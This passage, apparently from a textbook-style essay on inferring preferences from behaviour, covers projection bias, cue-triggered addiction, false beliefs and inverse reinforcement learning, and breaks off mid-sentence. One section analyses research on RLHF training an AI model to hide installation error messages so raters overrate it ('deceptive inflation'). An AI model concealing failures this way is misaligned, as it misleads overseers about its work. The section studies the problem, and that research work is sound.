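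Walter Mischel's experiments with children support the same conclusion. A child could have a small treat at once or a better one after waiting alone for the experimenter to return. Children found it harder to wait when they could see either treat, even the better one. A photograph of the better treat helped them wait. Discounting can't easily explain this, because the delay was the same. Loewenstein's explanation is that seeing the real treat made the children hungrier, while the photograph reminded them what they would gain.

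Timing still matters in Loewenstein's account, but only because expecting a reward soon can set off an appetite. Alice, for example, set out for the vegetarian café and stopped for a donut on the way. A discounting model predicts that she will stop whenever she passes the donut shop. On Loewenstein's account, she might walk past after a large lunch, or when the shop door is shut and she can't smell anything. A modeller who records only her route would have to treat the days she walks past as noise.

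### Misjudging a state from outside it

People also misjudge visceral factors that they aren't currently feeling. According to Loewenstein's remaining propositions, current feelings have a mild influence on decisions about the future, and people underestimate how much visceral factors will affect their behaviour and later forget how strong the effect was. He argues that all of this also applies when people judge others.

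Underestimating a future craving is different from giving it little weight, and the two have opposite effects on whether people take precautions. Someone who expects to be sleepy tomorrow but gives that feeling little weight will put the alarm clock out of reach, while someone who doesn't foresee that sleepiness will keep them in bed sees no need to move it. So a modeller can't conclude from a smoker's lack of precautions that the smoker doesn't want to quit, because the smoker may not foresee the craving.

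Memory doesn't correct the mistake well. Loewenstein cites a 1993 study in which Stephen Morley asked people to recall a painful event. 41% could not remember anything of what the pain felt like, and nobody felt it again as they recalled it. A 1994 study by Gold suggests that people can do better with help. One group of gay men vividly recalled an occasion when they had unprotected sex, identified the justifications they had used at the time, and judged how reasonable these now seemed. Later, 17% of them had unprotected sex at least twice, compared with 42% of a control group and 41% of men who saw educational posters.

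Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, turned the forecasting error into a formula. Let u(c, s) be the utility of consuming c in state s, such as hungry or sated. Someone now in state s′ who predicts this utility arrives at

ũ(c, s | s′) = (1 − α) × u(c, s) + α × u(c, s′)

The number α, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the projection bias. At α = 0, people forecast their tastes correctly, and at α = 1, they expect to feel exactly as they do now. In between, they correctly foresee which way their tastes will change but underestimate how much.

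Smokers' forecasts fit this pattern, though the evidence is not conclusive. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a survey in which 15% of high-school students who smoked less than a cigarette a day thought they might be smoking in five years, but 42% were. They note that overconfidence about self-control could explain part of the gap. Loewenstein (1999) similarly reports in *A Visceral Account of Addiction* that smokers tend to predict they will smoke less in future and are generally wrong.

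A study of patients being treated for heroin addiction with buprenorphine, a substitute drug, gives more direct evidence. At a clinic visit, the patients chose between extra money and an extra dose to be given five days later. Those who chose just before getting their dose at that visit valued the extra one almost twice as highly as those who chose just after, even though the timing of the choice would not affect their craving five days later.

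### The snack experiment

Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, tested how current hunger affects the food people choose for later. They offered each of 200 employees in Amsterdam a free snack to be delivered in a week. The healthy options were apples and bananas, and the unhealthy ones were crisps, coated nuts, Mars bars and Snickers. People chose either right after lunch or late in the afternoon, and the experimenters told them at which of those times the snack would arrive. A week later, the experimenters came back and let everyone choose again, without mentioning the earlier choice.

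There were 50 people in each group. The last column below follows from the numbers who switched:

| When choosing in advance | When the snack arrived | Chose unhealthy in advance | Chose unhealthy on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 78% | 92% |
| Sated | Hungry | 56% | 88% |
| Hungry | Sated | 42% | 82% |
| Sated | Sated | 26% | 70% |

People took their future hunger into account, but their current hunger also affected their choices. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that the groups whose hunger was the same both times show true preferences. If so, the other two groups' forecasts fell between the extremes, as the formula predicts. Converting the percentages into values with the Boltzmann formula gives a rough α of 0.44 for sated people choosing for a hungry afternoon, and 0.31 for hungry people choosing for after lunch. Read and van Leeuwen found no reliable difference between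 the two kinds of error.

Projection bias doesn't fully explain the choices people made on the day. Those who had chosen after lunch, for a snack to be eaten after lunch on another day, had no change in hunger to predict, yet the share choosing an unhealthy snack rose from 26% in advance to 70% on the day. Read and van Leeuwen attribute this to the extra weight that people give to immediate rewards. Loewenstein might reply that a Mars bar within reach creates its own appetite. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the snack became immediate and came within reach at the same moment. *Making snack food choices* (Medical Xpress, 2008) describes a later Dutch study that found a smaller shift in the same direction, with 27% switching to an unhealthy snack after a week.

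Both biases affect how a modeller should interpret a purchase. Suppose an exercise bike costs 120, lasts 100 days and is worth an average of 1 a day to its owner. Its total value is 100, so it isn't worth buying. But on a day when the buyer feels enthusiastic and values it at 2, an α of 0.4 makes it seem worth 100 + 0.4 × 100 × (2 − 1) = 140. The person buys it, and a modeller who assumes accurate forecasts concludes that it is worth at least 120 to them.

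Mistakes in the other direction don't cancel this out, because someone who wrongly declines the bike on a gloomy day can still buy it tomorrow, while a purchase may be hard to undo. The more often someone visits the shop, the more likely they are to be there on a day when they feel enthusiastic enough to buy. Loewenstein and colleagues offer this as a partial explanation of why members of some health clubs paid about $17 a visit on monthly contracts when they could have paid $10 each time. The last section explained an unused gym membership by naive discounting, and the membership alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

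### When a cue takes over

People with projection bias still choose what they expect to like. Bernheim and Rangel (2004), in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, propose that addicts sometimes take drugs without choosing in this way. Their model has three premises: addicts' drug use is often a mistake, past use makes people sensitive to cues that trigger such mistakes, and addicts understand this and try to manage it. A cue might be a place, person or smell that the addict associates with the drug. The summary *Bernheim and Rangel (2004) on Cues and Addiction* (2015) explains that a cue can put the addict into a "hot" mode, in which they take the drug whatever their preferences.

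In the calmer "cold" mode, the person plans ahead and allows for the risk. Bernheim and Rangel write the value of being at addiction level s as

V(s) = max [u + σ × b + δ × ((1 − σ) × V(s − 1) + σ × V(s + 1))]

The person chooses an activity that exposes them to cues, one that avoids cues, or rehabilitation. If exposed, they also choose whether to use the drug deliberately. The activity is worth u, using the drug adds an immediate payoff b, and δ is an ordinary discount factor. The probability of use is σ. Using the drug raises the addiction level by one and abstaining lowers it by one, within fixed limits. Unlike in an ordinary planning model, σ can be well above zero even when the person intends to abstain.

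This changes what a modeller can infer from the smoker who lights up on nine evenings in ten. Suppose cues trigger the hot mode, in which the smoker always smokes, on a fraction h of evenings, and the smoker is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 on the others. The overall rate of 0.9 must then equal h plus (1 − h) times the rate of smoking in the cold mode. For simplicity, the example ignores any attempt to avoid cues.

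| Evenings in the hot mode | Smoking rate in the cold mode | Inferred preference |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | Smoking is better by 2.2 |
| 50% | 80% | Smoking is better by 1.4 |
| 80% | 50% | Indifferent |
| 85% | 33% | Abstaining is better by 0.7 |
| 89% | 9% | Abstaining is better by 2.3 |

Every row fits the record equally well. Lowering β in some situations could not produce the last two rows, because the smoker always smokes in the hot mode but would smoke only half the time even at β = 0.

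To find the right row, the modeller needs to know how often cues control the smoker's behaviour. A record of where the smoker was each evening would help, especially if some evenings had no cues. It would also help to see the smoker avoid a favourite bar or pay for rehabilitation, since people who understand their own susceptibility have a reason to do both. But these inferences rely on the model's premises, because a smoker might avoid the bar for another reason, such as no longer liking the music.

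The hot mode is an extreme assumption because it gives the "hot" self complete control of the decision. *A foundation for cue triggered behavior* uses a milder version of the dual-system idea, in which a cue gives the "hot" self more weight. The paper also applies this version outside addiction, for example to someone who donates after seeing a picture of a starving child.

### What pooled data hide

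Most records of behaviour don't include hunger or craving, so a modeller has to pool choices that people made in different states. As an invented example, suppose an office worker picks crisps over an apple 80% of the time when hungry and 20% of the time when sated. At β = 1, crisps are better by ln 4, about 1.39, when the worker is hungry, and the apple is better by the same amount when the worker is sated. If the modeller doesn't know which choices were which, the answer depends on the mix:

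| Share of choices made when hungry | Crisps chosen overall | Inferred preference |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 74% | Crisps are better by 1.05 |
| 50% | 50% | Indifferent |
| 10% | 26% | The apple is better by 1.05 |

None of these answers describes the worker at any time of day. In the middle row, the worker appears not to care, or to choose at random, despite having a clear preference in each state. A food-delivery app's data might look like the top row if people mostly open the app when they are hungry. Collecting more orders through the same app would make the estimate more precise, but the estimate would still depend just as much on when people order.

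Recording hunger solves this part of the problem. With 50 choices from each state, the recorded choices are over 200 million times as probable under a model with a separate value for each state as under a model that assumes indifference. Time of day or time since the last meal may substitute well enough for asking people how hungry they are. Letting only β vary by state would not be enough, because β doesn't affect which snack is better.

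The modeller can now predict that the worker will take crisps at half past four and an apple after lunch. But an assistant choosing what to put in the worker's desk drawer for the afternoon also has to work out whether the crisps would be good for the worker or are only hard to resist.

### Does the state belong in the reward or in the planner?

One way to model the worker is to put hunger in the reward function. Crisps are then worth 1.39 more than an apple when the worker is hungry and 1.39 less when the worker is sated, and the worker chooses well in both states. The other way is to put hunger in the planner. The apple is then always worth 1.39 more, but hunger adds 2.77 to the apparent value of crisps. Both models give the same probability to every choice in the example, but an assistant using the first should supply crisps, while one using the second should supply apples.

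Loewenstein's separate v and v_d also allow models in between. If hunger really raises the relative value of crisps by 1 and the other 1.77 is distortion, the apple is still better for the hungry worker, by 0.39. If the real increase is 2, crisps are better by 0.61. Crisps are better only if more than half of the effect of hunger is real, and these choices can't show whether it is.

In some cases the state clearly belongs in the reward. As Loewenstein says, it makes sense to eat when hungry and to take painkillers when in pain. An assistant that treated thirst as a bias would withhold water from thirsty people because they hadn't wanted it an hour earlier. The women who asked for anaesthesia during labour probably knew more about the pain than they had when they planned to do without it. In a 1988 study that Loewenstein and colleagues cite, 10% of healthy people said they would accept a gruelling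 course of chemotherapy to live three months longer, compared with 42% of people who had cancer. A natural reading is that time becomes more valuable as death gets closer and healthy people fail to foresee this. It would be a mistake to overrule the patients because they were calmer when they were well.

Other cases favour the planner. Loewenstein describes people with phobias who know that the thing they fear is harmless but can't act on that knowledge. He also quotes an account of a former heroin user who rushed out to find the drug while knowing that it was a disaster for him. These people disagree with their own behaviour even while the state lasts. A stranger case is a patient who had gained more than a hundred pounds after brain surgery. She told her examiners that she wasn't hungry and didn't want a steak, then minutes later ran to a lunch table, pushed people aside and stuffed food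 into her mouth with both hands. A reward function that placed a high value on food would explain her behaviour, but it would hardly describe what she wanted.

In *Addiction, Cognition, and the Visceral Brain*, an earlier draft of their theory, Bernheim and Rangel (2002) argue that an addict's plans are a better guide to what they want than their cue-triggered choices. In their account, cues lead the brain to work with an incomplete picture of the decision but leave the underlying preferences unchanged. This is plausible for a recovering addict who walks past a place where they used to take the drug, but less so for one in withdrawal, when taking it relieves real suffering. Even one addict may therefore need both a model in which cues cause mistakes and one in which preferences change.

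The intensity of a visceral state is only a rough guide to whether a choice made in that state reflects what the person wants. Loewenstein thinks people deal fairly well with weak visceral factors and badly with strong ones, but a strong one can also be a very good reason for a choice, as when someone in severe pain wants a painkiller.

Some mistakes are identifiable whichever model is right. Suppose hunger belongs entirely in the reward, and the hungry worker orders a snack to eat after tomorrow's lunch. With α = 0.4, crisps seem worth 0.6 × (−1.39) + 0.4 × 1.39 = −0.28 relative to the apple, so the worker orders them 43% of the time, against 20% when choosing after lunch. The extra orders are errors even if every craving is a genuine want, because the hunger will be gone when the snack arrives. An assistant could reasonably ask the worker to confirm the order after lunch. Loewenstein and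 colleagues see a similar purpose in laws that let consumers cancel certain purchases within a few days.

### When the people rating AI responses are distressed

The same problem could affect RLHF, which trains language models on people's comparisons of responses. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that raters who work under prolonged stress or read distressing material may come to favour responses that offer immediate sympathy and unconditional validation over ones that move on to practical help. The reward model would then learn an average over the raters' states, just as the pooled snack data give an average over hunger.

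Their calculation starts with the probability p₀ that unaffected raters prefer one response to another. If a fraction f of the ratings come from raters in a shifted state, and the shift changes the probability by d, the overall probability becomes

p = p₀ + f × d

With f = 0.2 and d = 0.15, an even split becomes 53% to 47%. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these ratings gives the favoured response an extra reward of ln(0.53 / 0.47), or about 0.12. Further training can magnify this effect. In idealised RLHF, the odds of producing the favoured response rise by a factor of exp(0.12 / λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. With an illustrative λ of 0.1, the odds more than triple.

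Hiring more raters would not remove the shift if the new raters worked under the same conditions. Raters who share conditions may also make similar errors, so each additional rater provides less new information. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. This correlation makes the average shift harder to estimate but doesn't make it larger. Testing the reward model on held-out ratings from the same people wouldn't reveal the shift, because those ratings would contain it too.

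The mathematics is sound given its assumptions, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose the values of f, d and the correlation as illustrations and did not estimate them from real preference data. The evidence they cite of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where workers see violent and abusive material. They acknowledge that there is little direct evidence about people who compare responses. They did not measure the raters' states or any effect of those states on ratings.

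They propose a pilot study to see whether emotional validation can be measured reliably in the responses of one open model at three successive stages of training. Even a clear result wouldn't show that raters' distress was the cause. To test that, a researcher would need to assign raters to different conditions in an experiment, or follow the same raters over time using the records some companies hold of what raters read and for how long.

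Raters are supposed to judge what is good for the user, whatever their own mood, which is a reason to treat a rater's distress as a bias in the planner. But if Loewenstein is right that people underestimate states they aren't in, calm raters are biased too. They may undervalue a sympathetic response to a user who is grieving or frightened, and a rater who has recently felt the same way may judge it better.

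## Incomplete information and false beliefs

People who choose calmly and plan well can still seem to act against their own interests because of what they know or believe. Suppose a woman can go to either of two shops. The nearby one is worth 10 to her if it is open and nothing if it is closed, and she thinks there is only a 20% chance that it is open. The other shop is worth 5 and never closes. The nearby shop has an expected value of 0.2 × 10 = 2, which is less than 5, so she goes to the other one.

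In fact, the nearby shop was open. A modeller who assumes she knew this will see her choose a shop worth 5 instead and wrongly conclude that the nearby one is worth less than 5 to her. An assistant built on that conclusion would have no reason to tell her that the shop is open, although telling her would double the value of her trip.

There are several possible reasons why she passed the nearby shop, and different evidence would support each:

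| Explanation | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| She doesn't know whether the shop is open today | She goes there when a reliable sign says that it is open |
| She has a false belief about how to get there, such as thinking that a bridge is closed | She also avoids the bridge on trips to other places |
| She is new to the area and still learning | Her choices change after she has tried both shops |
| She knows something that the modeller's data omit, such as a notice about a broken freezer | Her choices match the dates of the notice once someone records them |

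### Why belief and reward can trade off exactly

To allow for beliefs, a modeller replaces the value of an action with its expected value under the person's beliefs, as Evans and colleagues did for walkers who might not know that a restaurant was closed:

EU(a) = Σ b(s) × U(s, a)

P(a) ∝ exp(β × EU(a))

The sum runs over the states that the person thinks possible. The person gives state s the probability b(s), and U(s, a) is what action a is worth in that state. With β = 1, the woman goes to the shop that never closes on 95% of trips. She would do exactly the same with any of these combinations of belief and reward:

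| Her belief that the nearby shop is open | What it is worth to her if open | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 2 |
| 50% | 4 | 2 |
| 20% | 10 | 2 |
| 10% | 20 | 2 |

Her choices depend only on the product of belief and reward, so they can't reveal either one alone. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) gives a general method, based on Bayes' rule, for inferring a person's goal and changing beliefs together from their actions. But Bayes' rule can't distinguish between the four combinations here, because any given trip is equally probable under all four. Even after a thousand trips, the modeller's initial odds between them would be unchanged.

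Changing the value of the other shop doesn't help either. If it fell gradually, the woman would switch shops when it reached 2, which again gives only the product of her belief and her reward. The modeller has to change her belief without changing her reward. If a reliable sign shows that the nearby shop is open, she will go there on 99% of trips if it is worth 10 to her, but on only 27% if it is worth 4.

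The problem gets worse as situations get more complicated. With 10 states and two actions, a modeller can observe 10 choice probabilities, but Rawat and Rust count 211 unknowns behind them: a discount factor, 10 rewards and 200 beliefs about the chances of moving between states.

Economists usually deal with this by assuming that people's beliefs are correct, though the assumption can be easy to miss. Rawat and Rust describe work by Lee and colleagues (2026) on readers of serial fiction, who decide after each episode whether to keep reading. Nobody knows how to write down what readers expect from the next episode, so the method uses the episodes that followed. In effect, it assumes that readers' expectations are right on average. If readers stopped because they wrongly expected a dull episode, the method would attribute this to their tastes.

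### What choices under uncertainty reveal

If people's beliefs are correct and the modeller knows them, their uncertainty makes it easier to infer what they want. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, give the example of an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. If tests were perfect, every doctor who preferred being right to being wrong would make the same decisions, so those decisions wouldn't show how a doctor weighs a needless treatment against a missed heart attack. When the diagnosis is uncertain, the doctor has to weigh the two errors, and the decision is evidence of how they do it.

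Laidlaw and Russell scale the losses so that a needless treatment has a loss of c and a missed heart attack has a loss of 1 − c. If the chance of a heart attack is q, the expected loss is (1 − q) × c from treating and q × (1 − c) from not treating, so treating is better when q is above c. A doctor with c = 0.1 therefore treats patients whose risk is above 10%, and to infer c the modeller only has to find the risk at which the doctor's decisions switch.

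Their main theorem gives the number of decisions that is enough to find c to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ:

number of decisions ≥ ln(2 / δ) / (p × ε)

Here p measures how common borderline cases are. At least a fraction p × ε of patients must have a risk between c and c + ε, and at least the same fraction must have one between c − ε and c. If patients' risks are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, p is 1, and 185 decisions are enough to find c to within 0.02 with 95% probability. If borderline cases are a tenth as common, it takes about 1,850 decisions. If every case is certain, c can't be found this reliably from any number of decisions.

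The theorem covers one-off choices between two actions, made by someone who minimises expected cost and for whom the right decision is always better than the wrong one. The modeller must also know how the doctor's information relates to the true risk. Laidlaw and Russell extend the result to doctors who ignore some of the evidence or give it the wrong weight. If the modeller knows which evidence the doctor uses, the formula is almost unchanged. If the modeller doesn't know, the number of decisions needed grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, and the result requires a further technical condition.

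These extensions still assume that the doctor sets the best threshold for the evidence they use. Suppose instead that a doctor with c = 0.2 thinks every patient's risk is twice what it really is. This doctor starts treating at a true risk of 10%, so the modeller infers that c is 0.1. The modeller then concludes that the doctor considers a needless treatment a ninth as bad as a missed heart attack, when the doctor really considers it a quarter as bad. As with the shops, different combinations of beliefs and rewards explain the same choices. If the doctor wrote down an estimate of each patient's risk before deciding, the modeller could see the error.

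### Mistaken beliefs about how actions work

Instead of assuming that beliefs are correct, a modeller can start with tasks that have a known reward. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, used such tasks to infer what people think their actions do. They calculated values from the person's believed chances of moving between states, T, in place of the real ones:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × (r(s, a, s′) + γ × V(s′))

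In the standard method, the modeller knows T and searches for the reward r. Reddy and colleagues instead fixed r and searched for the T that made the person's actions most probable under the Boltzmann formula. The modeller can then use this T to infer an unknown r on new tasks.

Watching someone do one task with a known goal is not enough to infer what they think each button does. If the goal is always the same square, any button press makes sense for a person who thinks every button leads straight there. Tasks with different goals rule out this explanation, because the same belief has to explain the person's behaviour in all of them.

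Reddy and colleagues simulated a user moving through a seven-by-seven grid who had mixed up the four direction buttons. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning failed to recover the reward from this user's behaviour, but it succeeded when it used the user's inferred beliefs about the buttons. Inferring the reward and the beliefs at the same time worked better than chance, but much worse than learning the beliefs from known tasks first.

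Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, the spacecraft game, with nine possible landing sites. They often crashed, and their play made more sense if they thought the game ran more slowly than it did. Reddy and colleagues used this inferred belief in a program that helped them play. For each button press, the program worked out where the player expected the craft to go, then took the action that would bring it closest to that point. Players landed significantly more often with help. When asked whether the game carried out their intended actions, they gave an average rating of 5.25 out of 7 with help and 2.75 without.

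This shows that the help worked, but is weaker evidence of what the players believed. The craft moved 30% more slowly with the help, which might make the game easier for anyone. People with slow reactions might also play as though the game were slower than it is. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that a player could know the physics perfectly and still plan with a simplified version of it. Researchers could check by pausing the game and asking where the craft will be a second later. If a player answers correctly but still crashes, a false belief is probably not the reason. The study also didn't test whether inferred beliefs help to recover a real person's unknown reward.

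Economists have since used known rewards in the same way. Anderson and colleagues (2025) inferred what professional tennis players believe about their serves. Rawat and Rust explain that this was possible because it is reasonable to assume that a server only wants to win, and because the economists also limited the form the beliefs could take.

It is harder to find a task with a known reward that would reveal what a smoker believes about cigarettes. An experimenter could create one by paying smokers for accurate estimates of the health risks. But a smoker who states the risk correctly when paid may not be thinking of it when lighting a cigarette.

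### People who are still learning

A person's beliefs can also change while an observer is watching, as when someone new to a canteen is still finding out which dishes they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers an observer who sees what such a learner chooses but not how much the learner enjoys it. What the observer can infer depends on how the learner learns.

Some learners have "no regret", meaning that their average loss from not choosing the best dish shrinks towards zero. The observer can assume that such a learner's favourite is whatever they chose last time. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the learner loses at most f(T) in total over T lunches. An assistant that always orders the assumed favourite then loses at most 1 + f(T), so it does almost as well as the learner.

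But the observer may learn nothing about the other dishes. Someone who orders curry every day might like all the dishes equally, or might like only curry. Whatever the observer assumes will be wrong by a fixed amount in at least one of these cases, so the total error grows in proportion to the number of lunches. An assistant would know to order curry, but not what to order if the curry ran out.

A learner who continues to choose worse dishes now and then reveals more. The paper also considers learners who follow the Boltzmann formula with a known β and whose reward estimates approach the true values. The observer can then estimate the rewards from how often the learner has chosen each dish. The observer's average error also shrinks towards zero, as long as the learner's estimates improve fast enough and the learner keeps choosing every dish often enough.

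The learner's early choices can distort the observer's estimate for a long time. Suppose a learner with β = 1 spreads the first 30 lunches evenly over three dishes, then settles into choosing curry 60% of the time, soup 30% and salad 10%. The true gap in value between curry and salad is ln 6, about 1.79. After 100 lunches, the learner will have chosen curry about 52 times and salad about 17 times, so the observer infers a gap of only 1.12. After 1,000 lunches, the estimate is 1.71. Ignoring the first 30 lunches would give the right answer sooner, but the observer would need to know when the learning stopped.

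These guarantees are purely theoretical, and they assume that the learner eventually gets things right, which people don't always do. The woman who gives the nearby shop a 20% chance of being open may have found it closed on her first few visits and never gone back. Her choices then stay the same for years and look like they reflect settled preferences. Stable choices are therefore weak evidence that someone has finished learning. It would help more to know which options the person has tried and what happened.

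### Records that omit what the person saw

Sometimes the person knows more than the modeller. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük et al., 2026) describes doctors who correctly choose treatment A for the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B for the rest, whose blood pressure is high. If the records omit blood pressure, standard IRL may conclude that B is the better treatment and that doctors get it wrong a quarter of the time.

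A modeller who trusts the doctors would instead conclude that the records are incomplete, and may even be able to infer some of what is missing. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* assumes that the person knows the whole situation, which lets an observer infer hidden parts of it from the person's actions. In the same way, a doctor's choice of treatment A would suggest that the patient has low blood pressure.

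Benac and colleagues estimate how much information would have to be missing for the decisions to look near-optimal, without trying to recover it. They first fit a single reward function to all the records, then keep it fixed and add a separate adjustment for each patient. They make these adjustments as small as they can while still explaining the remaining choices. The average size of the adjustments is their measure of how much information may be missing.

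The measure worked well when information was hidden on purpose. In one set of tests, simulated travellers turned left or right at junctions because of facts that the modeller couldn't see. The average adjustment was 1.2 when one hidden fact determined one turn, 1.1 when one fact determined two turns, and 2.7 when two separate facts each determined one turn. In a cancer-treatment simulator, it rose from 0.54 to 1.65 as more of the patient's condition was hidden.

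The method was also applied to real records of how intensive care doctors treated low blood pressure. When the modeller knew only the time of each decision, the average adjustment was 13.66. Adding variables that barely predict treatment left it almost unchanged, at 13.56, but including all 14 clinical variables reduced it to 5.63.

The cause of the remaining 5.63 is less clear. Benac and colleagues point out that the records may lack things that doctors notice at the bedside. But because each patient gets a separate adjustment, differences between doctors' habits or goals could also produce it. So could mistakes, which the method assumes are rare. A researcher could test this by giving several doctors the same complete chart. If they still chose different treatments, missing data could not explain the disagreement.

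The assumption of near-optimal choice makes more sense for doctors than for the smoker, whose usual choice may be the mistake.

### Raters who see only part of what an AI did

In RLHF, raters may have to judge an AI system's work without seeing all of it. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, assume that raters work out what probably happened and compare expected rewards:

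P(o over o′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (E[G | o] − E[G | o′])))

Here o and o′ are what the rater sees of two pieces of work, and G is the total reward of what really happened. E[G | o] is the average of G over everything the rater thinks could have led to o.

In their main example, an AI assistant installs software and the rater sees only a log. The assistant can hide error messages. Suppose a successful installation is worth 6, a failure with visible errors is worth −4, and not trying is worth 0. Hiding messages makes either result of an attempt worse by 1, and half of all attempts succeed. (These numbers are invented.)

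The log of a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant would have hidden errors. If the rater thinks both are equally likely, the rater values this log at 5.5. An empty log means either a hidden failure, worth −5, or no attempt. If the rater gives a hidden failure only a 10% chance, the rater values an empty log at −0.5. On average, the assistant's options then look like this:

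| What the assistant does | True value | Value as the rater sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Tries, and shows any errors | 1 | 0.75 |
| Tries, and hides any errors | 0 | 2.5 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −0.5 |

Ordinary RLHF treats the rater's values as the true ones, so with these numbers it trains the assistant to hide errors unless the rater thinks an empty log conceals a failure more than 80% of the time.

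Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the assistant looks better by making the rater overestimate it more. A rater who is too suspicious can cause the opposite problem, overjustification, where the assistant gives up real value to avoid being underestimated, for example by filling the log with details the rater doesn't want.

They proved that at least one of these problems must occur whenever the policy that looks best to the rater is not truly best and the truly best policy does not look best. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations.

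Taking the rater's beliefs into account may not be enough to recover the rewards, even when those beliefs are known exactly. The rater's value of 5.5 for a successful log is the average of the true values, which are 6 when the assistant shows errors and 5 when it hides them. It is also the average of 1 and 10, which would make hiding errors better than showing them. More generally, the ratings can't rule out any change to the rewards that averages to zero under the rater's beliefs for every possible observation. If no such change exists, small errors in the modeller's account of the beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred rewards.

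In four small tests with simulated raters, Lang and colleagues compared ordinary RLHF with a version that was given the raters' beliefs. Ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while the other version found it in three tests. The researchers attribute one of those successes to luck, because the ratings in that test did not fully determine the reward.

The beliefs of real raters are harder to model, because they differ from person to person and nobody has a belief about every detail of a computer's state. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what raters expect about the features they care about, such as whether the software works. They also suggest combining cheap ratings based on partial information with more expensive ratings based on full information. If the same raters gave both kinds of rating for a sample of cases, the differences would show how their beliefs had misled them.

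### Beliefs about what happens next

Raters who see everything in a short clip of behaviour can still have false beliefs about what would happen after it. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose a way to separate these beliefs from the rater's goals. They assume that raters score a clip by adding up the rewards in it and then adding the future reward they expect from its last state:

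score = Σ r(s, a) + V(last state)

V represents what the rater expects, and it doesn't have to be correct.

Their example is a robot looking for treasure on a grid. A simplified version, with invented numbers, has a row of seven squares with the treasure at the right-hand end and the robot on the second square from the left. The treasure is worth 10 and each step costs 1. In clip A, the robot takes one step left. In clip B, it takes two steps right. The rater wrongly thinks that a robot leaving the row on the left reappears on the right, so after clip A the treasure seems to be only one step away:

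| Clip | Reward in the clip | Future reward the rater expects | Rater's score | Score with correct beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one step left | −1 | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| B: two steps right | −2 | 7 | 5 | 5 |

The usual RLHF model counts only the reward in the clip, so it predicts that raters will prefer A whatever they believe. Another model scores each action by how far it falls short of the best one. If the modeller calculates the shortfall from the real layout, the rater's choice of A suggests that something valuable is on the left. Marklund and Van Roy's model can explain the same choice by a high V for the left-hand square, without changing the reward.

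It can separate the two because V depends only on where a clip ends. If two clips end in the same square, V cancels out and the choice depends only on the rewards along the way. Marklund and Van Roy proved that, under two assumptions, if r and V together account for all of a rater's preferences between clips, then r ranks complete futures as the rater does. The first assumption is that some reward function can represent the rater's preferences over complete futures. The second is that the rater compares clips by imagining how each would continue, using the same beliefs every time, and believes that the clip doesn't affect how often each state occurs in the long run.

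The second assumption excludes beliefs about permanent consequences, such as a smoker's belief that cigarettes will cause lasting lung damage. The theorem also uses preferences over every possible sequence of states and actions, including ones that never happen in the real environment, but in practice a modeller has only a sample of comparisons. Marklund and Van Roy report that their method still recovered the reward efficiently in computational tests with false beliefs.

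The same idea could help with the woman and the two shops. The modeller could ask her to compare two completed trips, one where she bought what she needed at the nearby shop and one where she bought it at the other, instead of watching where she goes. Both trips end with her at home, so her beliefs about opening hours don't affect the comparison, and she should prefer the trip worth 10 to the one worth 5. This wouldn't help the rater looking at an empty log, because that rater doesn't know what has already happened.

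## Estimating how people plan from their behaviour

The corrections so far rely on the modeller knowing which bias to look for. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated how long the paper would take, but a modeller who explains the behaviour by hyperbolic discounting may conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night.

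A modeller who doesn't know which bias someone has can try to infer from their behaviour how they plan. Some methods assume that people plan correctly apart from one limitation, such as not looking far ahead, and estimate how severe it is. Others train a neural network on examples to learn the whole planning process. In general, methods that assume more need less data, but their results can suffer more if an assumption is false.

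### Limited foresight

People look further ahead in some situations than in others, and time pressure can reduce how far ahead they look. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built this variation into adversarial IRL, an existing method that trains two neural networks against each other. One is a policy that imitates a person's moves, and the other learns to tell the imitated moves from the real ones. The second network contains a reward function, which the method uses to train the policy.

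Kim and colleagues train four policies for each person instead of one. All four pursue the same reward function, but each adds up rewards over a different number of steps, h. For everything after those steps, each policy relies on a critic, a network that estimates how much future reward a situation will bring. The researchers then freeze the policies and fit a router, another network, which looks at the current situation and gives a probability to each planning depth. The predicted probability of an action is

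P(a | s) = Σ p(h | s) × π_h(a | s)

The sum runs over the depths, p(h | s) comes from the router, and π_h is the policy with depth h. Suppose, for example, that a car is approaching a pedestrian and there are only two depths. The depth-2 policy waits 80% of the time, and the depth-10 policy waits 30%. If the router gives them probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, the model predicts that the person will wait with probability 0.675.

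The researchers tested the model on two games. In one, 52 people guided a figure across busy roads within 30 seconds, and the depths were 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps. In the other, 47 people drove along a crowded highway, and the depths ran from 12 to 24 steps, or 2.4 to 4.8 seconds. The researchers kept back 8 of the 40 road maps and 4 of the 22 traffic scenarios for testing. They then measured how often the model's most probable action was the one the person took:

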